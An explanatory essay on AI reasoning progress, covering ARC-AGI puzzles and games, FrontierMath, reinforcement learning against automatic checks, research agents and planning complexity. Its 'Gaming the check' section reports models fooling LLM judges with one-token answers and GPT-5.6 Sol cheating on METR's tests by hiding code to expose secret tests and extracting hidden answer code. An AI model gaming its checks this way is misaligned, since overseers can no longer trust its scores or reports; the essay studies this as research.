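In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that five successes amount to mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer can always produce extra training pictures to fix a known failure. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when Marcus gave it a new prompt for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels.

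Memorised prompts can't fully explain the improvement, because Marcus also found that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Marcus and Alexander agree about most of what the program could do. Alexander himself reported a failure on a prompt for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven with a key in its mouth. He compared it to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expected the problem to be solved once a program could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. After Marcus published his criticism, Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that he had already addressed it in that passage.

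The failures Alexander and Marcus found probably have different causes. Alexander's prompt is long, and the risk of a mistake grows with every detail, as it does with every step of a robot's task. A generator that gets each detail right 95% of the time would get four independent details all right 81% of the time, but twelve only 54% of the time. A more accurate generator can handle longer prompts, but some prompt will always be too long. Much of Marcus's prompt is difficult because it asks for strange bodies. These are as rare in training pictures as the altered animals whose legs vision models miscounted, so better captions would do little to help.

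Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. But newer models keep getting the old examples right. In 2022 Marcus illustrated the problem with a horse riding an astronaut. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle. One picture can't refute a prediction about how easily a determined critic can find new failures. Marcus had also pointed to AI systems' poor scores on Chollet's puzzles. The puzzles offer better evidence because the organisers keep most of the test secret and run it on many systems.

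### Puzzles designed against memorisation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training data. He thought a better measure was how efficiently a system learns something new. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC, consists of puzzles drawn on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle has usually two to five examples in which an unstated rule turns one grid into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules involve only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

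*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a puzzle whose grid contains coloured rectangles with holes in them, alongside other shapes that also have holes. The rectangles are a key that shows which colour goes with each number of holes. If the red rectangle has two holes, every shape with two holes must become red, whatever its size or outline. To solve the puzzle, a person has to recognise the key, count holes, and match each shape to its colour. Associations stored from other puzzles don't help, because what red means can change from one grid to the next.

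Larger language models scored only slightly better than smaller ones on the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet said that scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Chollet and colleagues estimate that developers scaled up such models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score by any method stayed at about 34%. Many of the early successes came from programs that tried a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. Together, the entries to a 2020 contest solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly in this way. Brute force could therefore solve about half the test, which made it a poorer measure of reasoning than Chollet had intended.

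Two changes then broke the pattern. In the competition described in *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), the best score on the hidden puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, partly because of test-time training, in which a program adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. Weeks later OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long intermediate steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet and colleagues put the cost at about $200 a puzzle for the first run and $20,000 for the second.

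The extra computing power roughly halved o3's error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. This gain was expensive, and small compared with the jump from GPT-4o's score of 5% to the 75.7% o3 scored without the extra computing power. Most of the improvement came with the new kind of training and the long reasoning it made possible.

The puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combine several rules or make each step depend on the last. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. In May 2025 o3 scored 3.0%, below the 5% at which Chollet and colleagues consider a score meaningful. By the end of the year, a team from NVIDIA had won the annual competition with 24%, using a model of only 4 billion parameters, about a fortieth the size of GPT-3. The team trained the model on artificial puzzles it had generated and also used test-time training. A small model with the right training data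 therefore did far better than one of the leading commercial systems of a few months earlier.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a handful of possible moves, but no instructions and no stated goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones taught. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores each completed level by comparing the number of moves with that of a typical successful human player:

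level score = (human moves ÷ machine moves)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that matches the person on the first and then gets stuck scores only 6.7%. The best score at release was 0.50%, so the leading models mostly failed at levels intended as tutorials.

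Ten people tried each game, and the organisers kept it if at least two finished every level. The Foundation therefore reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48%, based on records of play on the public games.

| Test | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
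| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
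| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

No system did well on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 84.6% in nine months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra rather than 62.7%. Both figures come from the Foundation's own runs, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports in full. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that determines how much of its earlier moves and plans the model receives each time it chooses a new move. A language model retains nothing between requests unless the harness sends it back.

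OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, therefore had to work out the game almost from scratch at each turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

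Astra's 62.7% comes from the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The 99.9% comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's memory settings, and that run cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings, so most of the difference seems to come from what the model could remember.

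The 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing Astra with earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The 99.9% seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player also remembers the plan behind the last move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test.

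When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness with built-in advice, designed around a few public games, its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Opus 4.6 could evidently read the grids well enough once it had a strategy, so an inability to read them is unlikely to explain the models' low scores at release.

Astra's result also contradicted the test designers' expectation that machines would still need far more moves than people even after they could finish the games. With OpenAI's memory settings and the highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

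### Training towards the test

Secret test puzzles give less protection than they seem to. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Millions of repetitions could cover nearly every kind of puzzle in the secret set without anyone having seen that set. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a sign that something similar had happened, perhaps by accident. While working on a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

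The designers therefore made the secret games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. Suspicion still returned when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 by about ten points on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with it on Witness, where its lead over the older Opus 4.8 was also much smaller. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, one of the designers of ARC-AGI-3, replied that a bad result on a single game could be chance. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had also improved more broadly, though by less.

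It seems likely, then, that targeted training inflated some of the gains, at least for Opus 5, but didn't produce all of them. The comparison with Witness predates Astra, so it can't show how much of Astra's score carries over to unfamiliar games.

However this dispute ends, the record counts against the strict reading. *ARC-AGI-3* states that models trained only to predict text still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, after several more years of growth. Enlarging pretraining was not the cure, though pretraining may still be necessary, since the leading reasoning models start from large pretrained ones.

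Chollet's argument against scale was strongest against that reading, and he has since revised it. When o3's scores appeared, he said that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which he co-wrote, now argues that reasoning models can automate any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Elsewhere, it predicts that they will struggle with problems a person could reason about without special knowledge.

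This is close to the broad reading, but with added work for developers. If the new training carries over to unfamiliar problems, a cure in one field makes the next one easier. If it doesn't, developers will need new examples and a new automatic check for every field, and cures will take longer in fields where nobody can write such a check.

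## Mathematics, programming and research: reasoning with and without an automatic check

Developers can write automatic checks most easily in mathematics and programming. Many contest problems have a single number as their answer, so a program only has to compare two numbers. A computer can run new code against a suite of tests. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, checks every step of an argument, and plan validators do something similar for plans. Reinforcement learning can use these programs even though they cannot find solutions, because it only requires them to recognise one.

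The supervision reply depends on recorded reasoning being scarce, but an automatic check lets developers do without such records. They supply the problems and a way to grade the results, and the model writes the reasoning itself.

### How training with a check works

Training usually starts from a language model that has learned from a great deal of text and already solves some problems, if unreliably. It then repeats a short cycle:

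1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. The check gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the better answers become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
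5. The slightly changed model moves on to new problems.

The formula that many developers now use for step 3 comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They called the method group relative policy optimization. The "advantage" of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare.

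An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how well the model ought to do on each problem. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which saves the cost of that network. Both methods limit how far a single batch of answers can move the model. For each word, the training program maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the word's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, a word in a right answer gets no further push once it has become 20% more likely.

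Under the group formula, if all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of producing a right answer in a group of eight, so developers need problems that the model can sometimes solve. The method also gives every word in an answer the same advantage, so when an answer is right despite a blunder in its reasoning, training makes the blunder more likely too.

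These weaknesses matter less when attempts are quick to make and check. A computer can grade millions of answers, but a robot learning by trial and error is limited by how fast its arm moves.

### The gains in mathematics

DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment, which the company reported in January 2025, isolates the effect of this training unusually well. DeepSeek took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it on problems with checkable answers, without giving it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model stayed the same size, so the gain came from the new training signal and the computing power used to train on it, which is direct evidence for the broad reading.

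FrontierMath is a much harder test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes it as hundreds of original problems that would typically take a specialist several hours, or several days for the hardest. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a program grades the answer. Tier 4, the most difficult set, had 50 problems when it launched in July 2025.

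| Date | System | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | Original | about 5% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

Astra then solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

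Epoch changed the problem set during this period, releasing a second version on 12 June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If the original answer key was wrong for all 19, correct answers to every problem would have scored only 62% on the old set. The marketing agency Digital Applied, in *FrontierMath v2* (2026), says the correction raised scores across the board, so it probably accounts for part of the jump from 38% to 88%. It can't account for most of the rise since July 2025, because at least 31 of the Tier 4 problems were sound from the start and the best model at launch solved only two or three.

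According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the grading program also erred on one problem, rejecting correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. Epoch restored the points in January 2026. Such an error lowers a model's test score by a point or two, but in training it would teach the model to avoid the right answer.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private in the original Tier 4, but the results don't suggest that this access raised its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the 20 problems OpenAI had never seen and 25% of the 28 it could see, though there are too few problems for the difference to mean much. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, including five that OpenAI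 had never seen.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this progress came from reinforcement learning rather than better pretraining. OpenAI credits both for Astra. The FrontierMath record therefore reflects their combined effect over 14 months. R1-Zero shows that training against an automatic check can make a large difference by itself.

### Open problems and the limits of a proof checker

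Every FrontierMath Tier 4 problem has a known answer. Open problems have no known answer to compare against, so developers use Lean to check proofs.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult, all posed by Paul Erdős. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with $300 of computing and up to 72 hours. A solution counted only if it passed the check in Lean. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

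Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, usually with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but it also made 172 attempts at the problems it never solved. A reliable check was available throughout, so the lack of one cannot explain those failures. The work of writing in Lean may explain some of them. When an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's conjectures, the written argument took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the Lean version had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite.

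OpenAI has released far more results, but its success rate is similarly low. In October 2026 it released solutions to 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model, or roughly 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372, and that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

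Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but not that this statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet compared the two for OpenAI's new results. A related mismatch had already appeared in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, apparently by a different argument.

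People can make this comparison much faster than they can check a long proof. OpenAI's model also produced a 1,147-page argument that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. In November 2026 a committee of five physicists accepted the result after checking that the Lean version matched the problem. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

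### New ability or greater reliability

Training with an automatic check raises scores, but researchers disagree about why. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this training mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve. They use pass@k, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of which problems the model can solve at all.

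Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But before training, 128 attempts at either problem would almost always include a success, so its pass@128 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. Both versions got the same instructions, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models solved more when each had one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, an original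 model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Programming problems and questions about pictures gave similar results. In the researchers' own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts could guess the right number by luck. To test this, the team read the reasoning for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On a set of school-level problems, the original model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. Lucky guesses are nearly impossible in programming, where the code has to pass every test. The team also found that the original models already gave a high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

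In one of several replies, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and had another model judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead over the base model on AIME problems even with many attempts. This seems to conflict with what Yue and colleagues found by reading solutions, but they read only a few, and a model judge also makes mistakes.

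In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for longer, with more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. On some mathematics tests, though, they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities, in this case with a curriculum, which usually means ordering problems from easier to harder.

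The replies make it unlikely that reinforcement learning always causes the narrowing, and Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would remove it. Their result probably describes short training runs on familiar kinds of problem well, since the quickest way to raise the reward there is to repeat what already works. Larger models provide some indirect evidence. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved only 46% of the problems, including just one that no other run in Epoch's records had solved, so more attempts were adding little. Later models have solved more than 46% in a single attempt, but they may have had better pretraining as well as more reinforcement learning.

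The dispute matters less for brittleness than for predicting which fields will improve next. Even on Yue's account, the training makes errors rarer, and on a long problem greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a solution has ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 95% raises the chance of a complete solution from about 0.1% to 60%. But if training can only make a model more reliable at what it already does occasionally, an automatic check is of little use in any field where the model never succeeds, and developers would first have to improve the pretraining.

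### Research without an automatic check

Much valuable intellectual work, including AI research, has no answer key or test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report a small but careful experiment on such work. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so that the findings could not be looked up, and gave it to an agent, a language model that can use tools and work unattended. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

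One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for language model use and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a survey question about it had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. But the papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

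The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the graders' own. The problems began after experiments failed. The agents dropped promising hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets and seldom returned to them. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work, then wrote a paper arguing that no such signal would, which its grader called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

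Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company restricts its use for frontier AI research. However, when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

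The two rejections are more informative when compared with other AI research. Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small language model. The subject and tools are much the same, and the main difference seems to be that somebody had defined success in advance for these projects. The supervision reply would predict that agents do better under that condition.

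A missing check may not be the whole explanation. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch experiment in which leading models played a complicated board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned. The models didn't improve, even though the game had a definite result. But nobody retrained them on those games, so the experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning would have achieved.

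### Narayanan's argument and model judges

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who also worked on the experiment with Kirgis, suggests a general explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A model could write millions of legal arguments, much as a chess program plays millions of games, but nobody can tell it quickly and accurately which arguments are good. Legal reasoning may be limited by the lack of a quick, accurate check, which he calls a "verifier". Medicine may have a different limit, since a model can't reason its way to facts that no one has discovered. If Narayanan is right, these limits apply to people as well as machines.

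He offers this as a possibility and admits that a breakthrough could come at any time. The idea is plausible for law. Court verdicts take months and depend on the facts and the judge as well as on the quality of the legal argument. Models have huge quantities of briefs and judgments to imitate, so the idea doesn't imply that they will be bad at legal writing, but it does suggest that they will stay close to the standard of what they have read.

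Developers have responded by using another language model as the check. In the simplest version, a model marks each answer out of ten. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI instead gave the judge a rubric, a list of specific points for each question. For a medical question, the list might include a warning sign that a good answer should mention. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, their best version scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on overall marks. The result shows that detailed criteria make a better reward, but it is weaker evidence that the advice improved. HealthBench also relies on a model to apply a rubric, so the training may partly have taught the model to write answers that such judges score highly.

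A stronger result comes from mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no conventional program can grade. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), DeepSeek had experts mark proofs as correct, partly correct or wrong. It trained a grading model to reproduce those marks and point out flaws, and another model to check that the flaws were real. It then used the grading model's marks as the reward for training a model to write proofs. Using a lot of computing power on each problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90.

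This weakens Narayanan's argument, since a learned judge replaced a missing verifier and the scores came from a contest with its own standards. It is less certain how far the method extends. Mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a proof is valid once someone points out the faulty step, so the experts' marks were reliable. Lawyers often disagree about which of two arguments is better, so a model trained on their opinions to judge arguments would also learn their disagreements.

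The research agents also had their drafts judged by AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable reviewer could be used as a reward and might bring rapid progress. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. To be useful for training, a reviewer must also mark a poor draft lower than a slightly better one, because if every draft gets the same mark, all the advantages in DeepSeek's formula are zero.

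### Gaming the check

Reinforcement learning rewards any answer that passes the check. If a wrong answer passes, training makes similar answers more likely, so a small flaw in the check can lead to frequent errors.

Models used as judges are especially easy to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yulai Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed that many judges would accept an answer consisting of a single colon, or of only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training stopped solving problems and wrote only such openings. Retraining the judge on empty answers marked as wrong removed most of the errors, but only for the trick the researchers already knew about. DeepSeek had avoided learned judges when training R1-Zero because it expected the model to exploit them.

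Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how such exploitation develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large judge played the part of the people whose approval a developer really wants. Smaller judges learned from its marks, and the team trained models to please the smaller judges. The smaller judge's marks went on rising, while the large judge's marks rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the large judge's mark fitted the curve

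R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

where d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The mark is highest at d = e^(α/β − 1), and training beyond that point makes the model worse by the standard that matters. Larger judges gave a higher peak, so scale helps here too, but none of the judges allowed unlimited training.

Ordinary programs that check answers can also be gamed, even in software, where the checks are among the best available. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another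 it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating does not give a neutral estimate, because it leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The 270-hour estimate is also far beyond what the test can measure. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

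METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It did not determine why Sol cheats so often, but it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. Training on tests with similar loopholes could produce this habit, because a program that only counts passed tests rewards an exploit as much as an honest solution.

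## Planning puzzles and combinatorial difficulty

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. When the rules are exact, a computer can usually check a plan far more easily than it can find one. VAL, a program that planning researchers have used since 2003, steps through a plan to check that the rules allow each action and that the goal holds at the end. Formal planning therefore has the kind of automatic check that helped models improve quickly in mathematics. The supervision reply gives no reason to expect lasting trouble with formal planning, but the combinatorial reply does, so planning puzzles are a good way to test the combinatorial reply.

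### The combinatorial reply in detail

Training a speech recogniser on one speaker from Glasgow makes it a little better at recognising the next, but solving one planning problem may help very little with another that looks almost the same. For example, sending one package to a different city can change which truck should leave first and every step after that.

People who make the combinatorial reply usually rely on some mixture of four claims.

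1. The number of possible problems and plans grows so fast that no set of examples can cover more than a sliver of them.
2. For planning in general, every known method needs an amount of computation that, in the worst cases, multiplies with each addition to the problem.
3. A learned system gets each step right only most of the time, so a long enough plan will almost certainly contain a mistake.
4. Some tasks give a learner no sign of progress until every step is right, so training on answers alone never finds the method.

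Each of the four claims is true of only some tasks. If all four were true of every task, scale would help very little. For example, when each extra step multiplies the search by ten, a thousand times more computing power allows three more steps.

### Why stacking blocks is easy and stacking them efficiently is hard

Researchers have tested planning programs on Blocks World since the early 1970s. The solver starts with towers of labelled blocks on a table and has to rearrange them into specified towers. It can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it.

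Five blocks have 501 possible arrangements, ten have 58,941,091, and twenty have more than 300 billion billion. To count them, put the n blocks in a line, which allows n! orders, and cut the line into k towers at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps. The order of the towers on the table doesn't matter, so divide by k!, and then add up the results for every possible k:

arrangements = Σ C(n − 1, k − 1) × n! ÷ k!

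No training set could cover every arrangement of twenty blocks in Blocks World, but a learner does not need that coverage. It only has to find one rule, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This rule solves every problem in at most two moves per block.

Finding a shortest plan, however, is NP-hard, as Gupta and Nau (1992) proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. This means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable on every large problem, and most experts believe that none exists. Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty to deadlocks. Suppose that block A stands on C and block D stands on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Neither A nor D can go to its final place until the other has moved, so the solver has to put one of them on the table first, which adds a move to the plan.

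The length of a shortest plan is

m − q + r

where m is the number of blocks, q is the number already in their final position, and r is the smallest number of times that the solver has to put a block aside to break a deadlock. In the example, m is 4, q is 2 (C and E never move) and r is 1, so the shortest plan has three moves. Anyone can count m and q. The trouble comes from r, because in a big problem the deadlocks overlap and moving one block aside may break several at once. Choosing the fewest blocks is as hard as a well-known problem about cutting all the loops in a network. Without deadlocks, Gupta and Nau showed, a simple method finds a shortest plan quickly.

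A solver that accepts a slightly longer plan avoids nearly all of this difficulty. Gupta and Nau's simple method never produces a plan more than twice the shortest length, even when there are deadlocks. *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) cites experiments in which plans that unstack everything first were only about 1.22 times the shortest length on average. Slaney and Thiebaux's programs, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, handle ten thousand blocks in a second. In the *Planning by Rewriting* tests, IPP, a general-purpose planner with no special method for blocks, could not get past 20 blocks in 1,000 seconds. How hard a planning problem is in practice depends heavily on whether the solver uses the problem's structure.

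### What the complexity results cover

For planning in general, even finding any plan at all can be extremely hard. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) describes the world by a list of conditions that are either true or false, such as "the truck is in Paris". Each action requires some conditions to hold and changes others. With 50 conditions there are about a million billion possible situations, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if every action requires at most two conditions and changes at most two. Such problems can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, but experts believe that the time needed can be astronomical, and that these problems are harder than NP-complete ones such as finding the shortest block plan.

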